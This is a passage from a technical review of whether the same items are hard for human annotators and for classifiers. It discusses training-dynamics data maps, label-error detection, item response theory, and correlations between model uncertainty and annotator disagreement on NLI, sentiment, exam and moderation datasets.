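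To test whether they could use confidence to find such errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1 percent of WinoGrande's training items, all from the easy-to-learn region, and retrained the model. The flipped items moved toward low confidence. The researchers then trained a simple detector to distinguish flipped from unflipped items by confidence alone. It made no errors on a test set built the same way, while a detector that used only variability did much worse.

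They next ran the confidence detector on the original data. It flagged 31 WinoGrande items and about 15,000 of some 500,000 SNLI items. For each dataset, two of the researchers relabeled 100 items, half of them flagged, without seeing the original labels or the detector's verdicts. On WinoGrande, 67 percent of flagged items were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of unflagged ones. On SNLI, the figures were 76 and 4 percent. (The WinoGrande sample is hard to reconcile with the count, since 31 flagged items cannot supply 50.)

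These rates justify checking flagged items, but they imply that the detector missed most of the problem items. If 13 percent of WinoGrande's unflagged items were mislabeled or ambiguous, that would be about 5,200 items, against about 21 among those flagged. The same arithmetic for SNLI gives about 19,400 unflagged problem items and 11,400 flagged ones. Both estimates are rough, and the 4 percent for SNLI rests on only about two items. The figures also combine mislabeled items with ambiguous ones, and anyone studying whether the same items are hard for annotators and classifiers needs to separate the two.

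In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labeling errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 MNLI items, explained each label, and at least a month later judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this standard, 129 of 878 labels were errors. The researchers then trained a small model on the 500 items and ranked the labels by the average probability the model gave them during training, lowest first. The top 100 contained about 24 errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Ranking the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them put 42 errors in the top 100.

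Roughly 18 to 30 of the 100 labels that each training-based method ranked as most suspicious were neither errors nor attached to contested items. A larger training set might have given better results, but on this evidence low confidence is a weak guide to error where people have good reasons to disagree. Weber-Genzel and colleagues got better results when they ranked labels by the number of annotators and used average probability only to break ties than when they used either measure alone.

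The sequence of right and wrong answers can also help distinguish mislabeled items from hard ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that the entropy of a model's predictions did not reliably distinguish mislabeled images from hard images with correct labels. Throughout training, predictions for the mislabeled images mostly conflicted with the given label, while predictions for the hard images switched between matching it and not. The wrongly labeled complaint and the sarcastic remark in the table follow these two patterns.

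However, a label can be correct even if it persistently conflicts with the classifier's predictions. The sentence about the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival could be correctly labeled "harmless" and still get a high toxicity score in every epoch because the classifier has learned a false rule. Automatically removing such items would discard evidence of the classifier's mistake. *Smart Cuts* (2025) prunes hard-to-learn items when choosing training data for software vulnerability detectors, but an investigator comparing people with a classifier should have someone inspect these items and keep those with correct labels.

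Errors that annotators share are harder still to find. Flipping 1 percent of labels at random creates isolated errors, which conflict with what the model learns from the other 99 percent. For the coded slur about fruit, however, the classifier learned the annotators' shared mistake, so it gives the gold label a probability of 0.97 and the post falls in the easy-to-learn region. Until someone corrects the label, a data map cannot reveal an error that the annotators and the classifier both make.

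### How stable the scores are

The random seed used in training sets some of a classifier's starting weights and the order of the training items. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared runs with five seeds on WinoGrande and found an average correlation of at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. If 0.75 is the reliability of a single run, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.90 for the average of three runs and 0.94 for the average of five.

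Difficulty scores are consistent enough between training runs to estimate a correlation across thousands of items, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular item is hard. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier 40 times and computed several difficulty scores, including average loss. Scores varied more between runs for harder images. When they compared two averages of five runs each, the median image's rank differed by 3 to 10 percent of the length of the ranking, depending on the score. Between 5 and 20 percent of images were in the easier half according to one average and the harder half according to the other.

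An item's measured difficulty can also depend on the type of classifier. Swayamdipta and colleagues obtained similarly shaped maps from other models, but weaker models gave less distinct regions, and an item could move from one region to another. Kwok and colleagues found statistically significant changes in difficulty for many images when they changed the type of network. By contrast, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, found that items in a sentiment dataset kept broadly similar positions across four language models, one of them based on the much larger Llama. These results are compatible, since most items can keep roughly the same position while some move a long way.

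The training method also affects the results. Many developers now use LoRA, which keeps a pretrained model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Steele found that the loss on the most contested items rose during training with LoRA but fell with full training. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the correlation with annotators' entropy was 0.31 with a small LoRA adapter and 0.43 with full training. An estimate of shared difficulty for one version of a classifier may therefore not hold for a replacement trained differently on the same labels.

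### Choosing items, runs and epochs

For a moderation study, the most important choice is to measure difficulty on held-out items, which the classifier did not train on. Reviewers and classifiers both have to judge new posts, and a classifier can memorize the labels of posts it trained on. The SNLI heat map came from a model trained on the same development items that the map shows, so it measures how readily the model learned their labels rather than how well it would have predicted them without that training.

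The investigator can divide the dataset into five parts, train on four, and record the classifier's probabilities for the fifth after each epoch. Repeating this with each part in turn gives every item a held-out score and still uses every label for training. Near-copies of a post should stay in the same part, or the classifier will be scored on posts nearly identical to ones it trained on. With three random seeds for each split, the procedure takes 15 training runs.

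Training the classifier with several random seeds lets the investigator estimate how reliable the scores are, which the correction described earlier requires. Averaging an item's scores across seeds measures how hard it is for this kind of classifier. The chance that both checks miss a post on a live platform depends on the run the platform uses, so the investigator has to score that run separately on fresh items.

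Researchers should calculate variability across the epochs within each run and report differences between seeds separately. Pavlovic and colleagues pooled the last five of 40 epochs across six seeds. They found that for models trained on people's labels, most of the variability came from differences between runs, because each run had largely settled by then. A single run whose predictions kept changing could produce the same value, but it would have a different meaning.

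Which epochs to average depends on the purpose. Swayamdipta and colleagues used all of them, including the first, because one pass through a large dataset already adjusts the weights many times. They advise ignoring the earliest steps when measuring more often than once per epoch, and report that stopping before training has finished gives similar scores. An average over all epochs is a reasonable measure of how readily the classifier learns an item, but a poor measure of what the finished classifier will do. For example, the blunt threat has a confidence of 0.76 but a final probability of 0.90, and only the final probability matters for a classifier released after the fifth epoch.

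Moderation classifiers often give separate scores for categories such as threats, insults and hate. Lago and colleagues extended dataset cartography to such tasks by averaging the probabilities of all the labels that apply to an item. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, averaging reduced variability so much that the map lost its usual arch shape. Averaging can also hide a missed label. If a post is both an insult and a threat, and the classifier gives those labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25, the average is 0.60 even though the classifier missed the threat. The average also leaves out labels that do not apply, so it ignores false alarms. Making a separate map for each category avoids both problems.

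Finally, the investigator should save the probability of every label after every epoch, along with each item's identifier. If an expert later corrects a gold label, the investigator can then recompute the held-out confidence for that item without retraining the classifier. The investigator can also use the saved probabilities to compute the classifier's uncertainty without any gold label.

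## Comparing the two difficulties by item response theory

Annotator disagreement and gold-label confidence are different kinds of measure, so a weak correlation between them may come from the measures rather than the items. Item response theory, which test designers use to calibrate exams, measures difficulty the same way for people and classifiers. Both groups answer the same items, the investigator marks each answer right or wrong against the gold label, and a statistical model estimates how hard each item is for each group.

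### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each respondent an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A respondent whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. A respondent of ability 1 answers an item of difficulty 0 correctly 73 percent of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 27 percent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for the right and wrong answers.

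If everyone answers every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their share of correct answers. It is more useful when different people answer different items, as in most moderation datasets. Suppose two posts each receive three correct labels out of five, but the first post went to careful annotators of ability 1 and the second to careless ones of ability −1. A success rate of 60 percent implies that ability exceeds difficulty by about 0.4, so the first post has a difficulty of 0.6 and the second −1.4. An annotator of ability 0 would label the first correctly about 36 percent of the time and the second about 80 percent. Five votes give only a rough estimate, and the two panels must have some items or annotators in common. Otherwise, a high success rate could reflect either careful annotators or easy posts.

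A longer formula adds two more properties of the item:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, is how sharply success rises with ability. The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate of someone with very low ability. It suits multiple-choice exams better than moderation, because blind guessing between two labels is right half the time, but annotators who take a coded slur literally are nearly always wrong.

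All these formulas assume that one ability is enough to describe a respondent. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) collected nearly 1,000 people's labels for each of 180 sentence pairs from SNLI, the language inference dataset. They found that people used three separate abilities to recognize that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so they built a separate scale for each. A single ability is probably not enough to describe moderators either. A strict annotator may get every harmful post right and many harmless ones wrong, while a lenient annotator does the opposite, and a single score could make them look equally able. Investigators studying joint misses can avoid this problem by fitting the model to harmful items only.

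Test designers also drop items that fit the item response model badly or fail to separate strong respondents from weak ones. Lalor and colleagues kept 84 percent of the pairs on which SNLI's original five annotators had been unanimous, but only 53 percent of those with one dissenter. Dropping items this way improves the test of ability, but it removes many of the items that confuse people, so the remaining sample is worse for studying shared difficulty.

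### Why the two difficulties cannot be subtracted

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the Rasch formula's predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts usually set it at the average ability of the respondents. An item of difficulty 0 is then one that the average respondent has an even chance of labeling correctly, where the respondents are annotators on the human scale and classifiers on the classifier scale.

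Suppose an average annotator labels a post correctly 80 percent of the time and an average classifier 60 percent of the time. The post's difficulty is −1.4 for people and −0.4 for classifiers. If the classifiers were all one unit more able, the post's difficulty would be −1.4 for them too, but its rank among the posts by difficulty for classifiers would not change. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it can show whether people and classifiers find the same posts relatively hard, but not which group does better.

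Lalor and colleagues instead kept the human difficulties fixed and estimated only the ability of the classifier, an LSTM, which is an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The network labeled 96.5 percent of SNLI's unanimous "follows from" pairs correctly, but its ability score on the calibrated pairs of that kind was only at the 45th percentile of annotators. On contradictions with one dissenter, its accuracy was 78.9 percent and its score was at the 96th percentile, because people found those pairs much harder. This is a fair way to compare overall performance, but it assumes that items have the same relative difficulty for the network as for people, which a study of shared difficulty has to test.

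### From human difficulty to artificial crowds

In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2018), Lalor, Wu and colleagues tested whether difficulties estimated from people predict a network's errors. They used the 180 sentence pairs and added 134 phrases from movie reviews, which 1,000 people rated as positive or negative. They trained three kinds of network on samples ranging from 100 items to the full training set, then used an item's human difficulty and the amount of training data to model the chance of a correct answer.

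All three networks did better on items that people found easy, and extra training data helped most on those items. On the movie reviews, two of the three became less likely to get the hardest phrases right as the training set grew. If moderation classifiers learn in the same way, more training data will remove their errors on easy posts first, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be on posts that people also get wrong.

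The 2018 results do not include a correlation between the two difficulties. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) estimated one by having "artificial crowds" of networks answer the same items as the human annotators. For each task, they trained 1,000 LSTMs on random samples of the training data and deliberately made some of the labels wrong, so the networks' abilities varied widely, as people's do. They fitted one Rasch model to the people's answers and another to the networks', then repeated the comparison with the Neural Semantic Encoder (NSE), a more complex network with an added memory.

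| Task | People and LSTMs | People and NSEs | Two halves of the human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

*Spearman correlations between item difficulties.*

The last column is the most informative. When the researchers split the human data in half and fitted each half separately, the two orders of difficulty were almost identical. Noise in the human measure therefore cannot explain why the networks' order was so different. Noise in the networks' difficulties is also an unlikely explanation. If humans and networks actually agreed perfectly, noise would lower the correlation to 0.50 only if the networks' difficulties had a reliability of about 0.25. This estimate uses the reliability correction, which is only a rough guide for rank correlations, but 0.25 would be very low for an average over 1,000 networks.

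An item's difficulty rank for people differed from its rank for networks by an average of about 40 places among the 180 language inference items and 30 places among the 134 sentiment items. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average differences would be about 60 and 45 places, so the observed differences were about a third smaller.

The items with the largest differences in rank suggest some reasons. The pair "Two dogs playing in snow" and "A cat sleeps on floor" has the gold label "contradiction". It was the easiest item for the LSTMs but the 168th easiest for people. Many people chose "neutral", which is reasonable, since a cat could be asleep somewhere else. The networks had probably learned SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. People found it fairly easy to infer that a girl unwrapping an item will find out what is under the paper, but this pair was among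 the hardest for both kinds of network. A review that recommended a film with just the name "Anthony Hopkins" was the 9th easiest for people, who knew the actor, and the 103rd easiest for the LSTMs.

Scoring may also have lowered the correlation for sentiment. People could rate a phrase as neutral, but the researchers counted "neutral" as positive, so anyone who found a mildly negative phrase neutral was marked wrong. "Still, it gets the job done", from a lukewarm review with a negative gold label, ranked 128th for people but 46th for the LSTMs. The LSTMs had learned from data without neutral phrases, so their task differed slightly from the one people were given.

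Wrong gold labels can raise the correlation, because they make an item look hard for everyone, human or network, who answers it correctly. One of the hardest items labeled "contradiction" for the networks paired a description of a man sweeping up trash with "A man is on vacation". Lalor and colleagues point out that "neutral" would be a defensible answer.

The samples were also small. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.53 for the correlation of 0.41 across 180 items, and about 0.16 to 0.48 for the correlation of 0.33 across 134 items. The set of sentence pairs excluded any on which SNLI's annotators had split three to two. Networks trained on scarce and corrupted data show which items are hard to learn under those conditions, but a platform needs to know which posts its finished classifier will miss. The 2019 networks are also much weaker than current models, and Lalor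 and colleagues expected better ones to agree more closely with people.

### Transformers and types of inference

Results from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave mixed support to that prediction. For *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022) had 27 people and 240 models answer 15 language inference items of each of seven types. The models were 183 transformers and 57 LSTMs, which differed in size and amount of training. The researchers compared people with models by the share of correct answers and by Rasch difficulty.

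| Type of inference | Share correct (Spearman) | Rasch difficulty (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional structure ("and", "or", "if") | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Lexical entailment (a dog is an animal) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Richer logic (time and number) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Morphological negation | −0.28 | 0.08 |

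*Correlations between people and transformers.*

The match was good for most types but failed for negation and richer logic. On negation, people were right more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the models. Because people made so few errors, the items varied little in human difficulty, which left little for the models to match. The poor match on negation therefore reflects the items more than how people and transformers handle negation. It does show that some items are easy for people and hard for models.

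The two columns also show how unstable correlations are with 15 items. Rasch difficulty and the share of correct answers should put the items in the same order if everyone answered all of them, so most of the difference between the columns probably comes from using Pearson instead of Spearman. The 95 percent interval is about 0.14 to 0.86 for a Pearson correlation of 0.61, and −0.38 to 0.62 for the correlation of 0.16 for richer logic. The data therefore cannot establish that the match is better for one type than for the other.

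Laverghetta and colleagues also chose types of inference on which training had substantially improved the models, and this choice may have favored a match. LSTMs did worse than transformers on most types but better on some, with a Rasch correlation of 0.69 for prepositional phrases. The study supports measuring shared difficulty separately for each kind of item. For example, a single correlation for all harmful posts could mask a strong link for threats and no link for coded slurs.

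### Agreement among models is not agreement with people

Recent benchmark studies often estimate item difficulty from models alone. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch-type models to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. For the 21 that did not test AI agents, it used 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and ran each model on each item several times. It then removed one model at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The Spearman correlation between the new and original difficulties averaged at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and the lowest for any single removal was 0.91.

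These difficulties are stable enough to describe what is hard for that group of models. But each new estimate used 11 of the original 12 models, so a high correlation was likely. Splitting the models into two groups of six, as Lalor and colleagues split their annotators, would have been a stricter test.

Even if the difficulty estimates from two groups of models matched perfectly, they would not show which items people find hard. Suppose a dozen toxicity classifiers all learned the false rule that gave the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival sentence a high toxicity score. Their results would make the sentence look hard to label as harmless, even with one classifier removed, although people find it easy.

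Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a related pattern when they asked language models to rate how hard exam questions would be for students. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the difficulty students actually experienced. Researchers without human answers therefore cannot use agreement among models as a substitute.

### Exam questions and current language models

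Exam boards have answers from hundreds of people to each item, which most moderation datasets lack. Several recent studies have given the same questions to language models. Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting item difficulties with those from real test takers. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested 13 models on licensing exams for doctors and physician assistants. They compared human difficulty with the probability each model assigned to the correct option, which is close to gold-label confidence.

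In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) used the same kind of probability for 18 models on questions in reading, history and economics. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from 35 models' answers, but compared those estimates with human ratings of difficulty rather than with people's answers.

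| Study | Questions | Measure for models | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | US medical licensing | Rasch, 21 models | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | English reading for learners | Rasch, 21 models | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues | SAT reading and writing | Rasch, 21 models | 0.30 |
| Li and colleagues | SAT math | Rasch, 21 models | 0.39 |
| Xiong and colleagues | US medical licensing | Probability, best of 13 models | 0.33 |
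| Xiong and colleagues | Physician assistant licensing | Probability, best of 13 models | 0.39 |
| Säuberli and colleagues | Intermediate English reading | Probability, each of 18 models | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| *RIDE* | Mathematics problems | Item response theory, 35 models | 0.34 |

*Spearman correlations, except for Säuberli and colleagues, who used Pearson. A positive figure means that the same questions were harder for both.*

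Most of these figures are close to those from the 2019 networks, which means that much stronger models do not agree much more closely with people. The intermediate English questions were also the best case in their study. Correlations in other subjects were mostly weaker, and on some fourth-grade history questions the models were more confident when students did worse. Säuberli and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on the correlations.

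Both medical licensing figures come from the same set of questions, so the difference between 0.13 and 0.33 shows how much the measure matters. At least 90 percent of Li and colleagues' models solved 76 percent of the questions, which left little variation in difficulty to compare. Probabilities can still separate a question that a model finds easy from one that it barely gets right. When Xiong and colleagues used only right and wrong answers, their best correlation on these questions fell to 0.27. (Picking the best of 13 models probably flatters all their figures somewhat.)

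Many questions that were hard for people were easy for the models. On the medical exam, 70 percent of the questions in the hardest third for people were each solved by over 90 percent of the models. The models did slightly better on the remaining questions, about 78 percent of which reached that level. Few questions were easy for people but hard for the models. On every exam, at most 1.3 percent of the easiest third were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

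Telling a model to answer like a weak student does not make its errors more human. Li and colleagues found that such instructions typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A crowd of varied ability requires models that themselves differ, as Lalor and colleagues' networks did.

Exam results apply only partly to moderation. Experts set the correct answers, and the models were not trained on the test takers' responses, so they had no direct way to learn the test takers' mistakes. A moderation classifier does learn from its annotators, which could make its errors more like theirs. Scoring schoolwork is a closer parallel, because people apply a written standard to someone else's text. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis of 890 results on scoring children's short answers, found that how well human scorers agreed on a question did not predict how well language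 models matched their scores. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were the hardest for models. But the study covered only ten questions and compared whole questions, not individual answers, so it cannot show whether people and models struggled with the same answers.

A model can also solve most of the items that people miss and still do worse on them than on the items people solve. In *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026), three people attempted each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed and 95.3 percent of the 57 that all three solved. Those 43 puzzles were just over a fifth of the set but accounted for about 12 of the model's 22 errors. A classifier could likewise catch most of the harmful posts that reviewers miss, while most of the posts it misses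 are ones that reviewers miss too.

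## Comparing annotator disagreement with model uncertainty

An investigator can compute a classifier's predictive uncertainty, or how undecided it is, from its output alone and correlate it with annotator disagreement. Unlike dataset cartography and item response theory, this comparison does not require marking people's or classifiers' answers right or wrong. A mistaken gold label therefore cannot make an item look hard for the classifier, but the comparison also cannot reveal when a classifier is confident and wrong.

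### Three measures of uncertainty

Output entropy applies the entropy formula used for annotators' votes to the classifier's probabilities. The second fan's post about a referee, with a score of 0.62, has an entropy of 0.96. Scores of 0.97 and 0.03 both have an entropy of 0.19, because entropy depends on how lopsided the probabilities are, not on which label they favor. Some studies use the highest probability instead, which ranks items in exactly the reverse order when there are two labels.

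Another measure treats several classifiers as a panel of annotators. Each classifier's most probable label counts as its vote, and the investigator computes the minority share or entropy of the votes. The result can differ sharply from output entropy. If five classifiers all score a post 0.55, the vote is unanimous even though each classifier's output entropy is high. Output entropy is low when three of them score the post 0.95 and two score it 0.05, but the vote is split.

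Conformal prediction produces a set of labels for each item, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The platform first decides how often the set may leave out the gold label, for example 10 percent of the time. It then takes a sample of labeled posts that the classifier did not train on and finds the cutoff that the gold label's probability meets or exceeds on 90 percent of them, with a small adjustment for sample size. If the cutoff is 0.35, the set for a new post contains every label with a probability of at least 0.35, so the post that scores 0.62 gets both labels and one that scores 0.97 gets only "harmful". The 10 percent limit holds on average, not for each post.

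With only two labels, set size can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. If a classifier is right on 98 percent of posts, the cutoff for a 10 percent omission rate will be above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.90, a post whose higher-scoring label scores 0.62 gets no label, so the most uncertain posts have the smallest sets. A platform can prevent this by choosing an omission rate below the classifier's error rate.

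Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez call all these measures reference-free because they do not use an item's gold label. Indicators that use it are reference-dependent, such as gold-label confidence and the share of models that get the item wrong.

### Classifiers as substitutes for annotators

Interest in how annotator disagreement relates to model uncertainty grew out of active learning, in which a classifier's uncertainty determines which items annotators label next. If those items also confuse annotators, the labels will be less reliable. *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005) tested whether they do, using 1,000 sentences from astronomy abstracts in which two doctoral students had marked the names of telescopes, celestial objects and similar things. The researchers trained two classifiers on different features of the text and measured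 how much their outputs differed. The students agreed less on sentences where the classifiers differed more, but the correlations were only −0.04 to −0.15.

In *Exploiting ‘Subjective’ Annotations*, Reidsma and op den Akker (2008) proposed training a separate classifier on each annotator's labels. If the classifiers disagreed about a new item, the annotators would probably have disagreed too. A researcher could then identify contested items without paying several people to label each one.

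Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, objected that classifiers trained on different annotators might also disagree about easy items, because they would make different errors. In their model, annotators agree on easy items but in effect toss a coin on hard ones. If the tosses in a cluster of hard items happen to favor one label, training can shift the classifier's boundary to fit them and leave nearby easy items on the wrong side. With 10,000 training items, 15 percent of them hard, they could not rule out such errors on about 1 percent of easy items. For one widely used algorithm, a larger training set would not solve the problem.

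In *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing* (2010), Brew, Greene and Cunningham studied economic news articles that non-expert annotators had judged for relevance and for positive or negative tone. For articles with more than ten annotations, they repeatedly split the annotators into two groups to see how well one group's consensus predicted the other's. They then correlated annotator disagreement with the uncertainty of two kinds of classifier.

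| Task | Between two groups of annotators | Between annotators and classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.74 | 0.57 and 0.60 |
| Sentiment | 0.82 | 0.32 and 0.32 |

*Spearman correlations.*

The human measure was more reliable for sentiment, but the classifiers matched it less well. With 0.82 as the reliability of the human measure, correcting for noisy votes would raise 0.32 only to about 0.35. Brew and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the classifiers' use of word counts, which did not separate positive from negative articles well.

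They also used each measure to order the articles added to the sentiment classifier's training set. Except at the very start, accuracy rose faster when they began with the articles the classifier was least certain about. When they ordered the articles by annotators' votes, accuracy rose faster if they began with the ones people agreed on most. If classifier uncertainty and annotator disagreement had been interchangeable, beginning with the articles people disagreed on most would have worked better.

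### Accuracy on contested items

The classifiers in these early studies were simple by current standards, and few datasets then had enough votes per item to measure disagreement well. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, addressed both problems with ChaosNLI. They collected 100 labels each (464,500 in total) for 1,514 items from SNLI, 1,599 from MNLI and 1,532 from αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. They required annotators to pass a test of easy items first, then mixed more easy items in with the real ones to catch carelessness. On 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items, the majority label among the 100 new votes differed from the majority label among the original five.

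The researchers trained nine transformer models and grouped the items by the entropy of each item's 100 labels. Accuracy fell from about 90 percent where people agreed most to about 50 percent where they agreed least. In the most contested group, most models scored no higher than 60 percent, and some did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common label. The αNLI items, which were a complete development set, showed the same trend, so it was not created by selecting contested items from SNLI and MNLI.

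When votes are close, the majority label is partly a matter of chance, which would lower any model's accuracy. To estimate how much, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from a separate group of people for 200 items in each dataset.

| Answers compared with the majority of the first 100 labels | SNLI items | MNLI items | αNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a second 100 labels | 94% | 86% | 97% |
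| Best of the nine models | 79% | 64% | 85% |

The models did much worse than a second panel, so chance in the majority label explains only part of their errors.

The models' probabilities were a poor guide to how people had voted. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between each model's probabilities and each label's share of the 100 votes, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. On the SNLI items, the best model's average distance was 0.22, compared with 0.06 for a second panel of annotators. On the MNLI items, giving each of the three labels a probability of one third would have come closer to people's votes than any of the models did. The larger version of RoBERTa predicted the majority label on these items more often than the smaller version, but its probabilities were slightly further from the votes.

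These models therefore tended to be wrong where people disagreed, without giving probabilities that reflected the disagreement. The link between human and model difficulty would look strong if model difficulty were measured only by errors, but might look weak if it were measured only by uncertainty.

### Eleven indicators on three datasets

Mickus and colleagues tested both kinds of indicator on the same items. They used one pool of 24 pretrained BERT models of different sizes, all trained on the same data, and another of five pretrained language models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Falcon and BLOOM). For SNLI and MNLI, they split the training set into fifths and trained each of the five language models separately on each fifth, which gave 25 classifiers per dataset. They evaluated both pools on the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They also used DynaSent,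 a sentiment dataset with five labels per item.

Six of the 11 indicators were reference-free, meaning they did not use the gold label. These were the minority share of the models' votes, the entropy of those votes, the models' average output entropy, and the average size of their conformal sets at three omission rates. The other five were the share of models that were wrong, the share of training checkpoints at which models were wrong, how low the gold label's probability was during training, and how late a model settled on the gold label, counted either in checkpoints or in network layers.

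| Indicator | SNLI | MNLI | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of models' votes | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.15 |
| Average output entropy | 0.39 / 0.28 | −0.01 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Conformal set size, 10% omission | 0.38 / 0.28 | −0.01 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| Share of models wrong | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Low gold-label probability over training | 0.44 / 0.37 | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.19 |

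*Spearman correlations with the entropy of annotators' labels, for models trained on majority labels. The BERT pool comes first in each cell and the billion-parameter pool second.*

Across all indicators and both measures of human disagreement, correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 on SNLI and from −0.02 to 0.25 on MNLI. On DynaSent the highest was 0.23, for models trained on soft labels. Even on SNLI, a linear fit to human disagreement explained less than 20 percent of the variance in any indicator.

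The choice of formula does not explain these low figures. On SNLI and MNLI, the two human measures correlated with each other at about 0.9, and the reference-dependent indicators correlated with one another at 0.9 or more. Noise in the votes is also unlikely to explain the low figures for those datasets, since each item had 100 labels, but it may have lowered the figures for DynaSent, where each item had five.

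Conformal set size was especially unstable. On DynaSent, with a 20 percent omission rate, its correlation with annotators' entropy was −0.13 for the billion-parameter pool. Mickus and colleagues suspect that the small training set caused this, because the correlation was no longer negative when they trained on more data. Empty sets could also have caused it, since if the models were right on more than 80 percent of items, the cutoff may have been too high for any label to reach on the most uncertain ones.

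Mickus and colleagues did not tune each model for its task, and they think more accurate models would probably show higher correlations. The near-zero results for BERT on MNLI need particular caution because the smaller models may have been undertrained. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was one millionth for all the MNLI models, a fiftieth of the software's default. Mickus and colleagues argue that a general indicator of difficulty should also work with imperfect models. Still, a platform that tunes its classifier carefully may see higher correlations than these.

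### Confidently right and confidently wrong

Reference-free indicators usually did worse than the others because they cannot distinguish a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose three posts have the gold label "harmful", and the classifier scores them 0.97, 0.50 and 0.03. Gold-label probability ranks them from easiest to hardest. Output entropy is 0.19, 1 and 0.19, so the post the classifier confidently gets wrong looks as easy as the one it confidently gets right. On a graph of entropy against error, such items form an upside-down U.

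The SNLI results for the billion-parameter pool show this pattern. Among items that most of the models got right, average output entropy had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of models that were wrong. Among items that most of them got wrong, the correlation was −0.56. When uncertainty is measured by disagreement among models, part of the reversal is arithmetic, since models that all give the same wrong answer have a high error rate and no disagreement. But the correlation with output entropy also reversed, so the models were confident on many of the items that nearly all of them got wrong.

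This weakens the correlation with human disagreement because the models failed more often on contested items. Mickus and colleagues expressed the difference as an effect size, defined as the chance that a random item most models got wrong had more annotator disagreement than a random item most models got right, with 50 percent meaning no difference.

| Pool | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT models | 72.2% | 58.1% |
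| Billion-parameter models | 66.7% | 61.3% |

These differences are modest, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce any of them. They support the ChaosNLI finding that models make more errors where people disagree. They don't show that people and models made the same mistakes, because the gold label was people's majority answer. When annotators split 52 to 48 on an item, a model that agrees with the minority is marked wrong. Mickus and colleagues also found a small group of items on which people mostly agreed and most models failed.

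A measure of model uncertainty that doesn't use reference labels can match human disagreement perfectly even when the model and the annotators share no errors. For example, Baan and colleagues' oracle reproduces the distribution of people's votes, so its uncertainty would match their disagreement, yet it always predicts the majority answer.

### Tests on emotions and images

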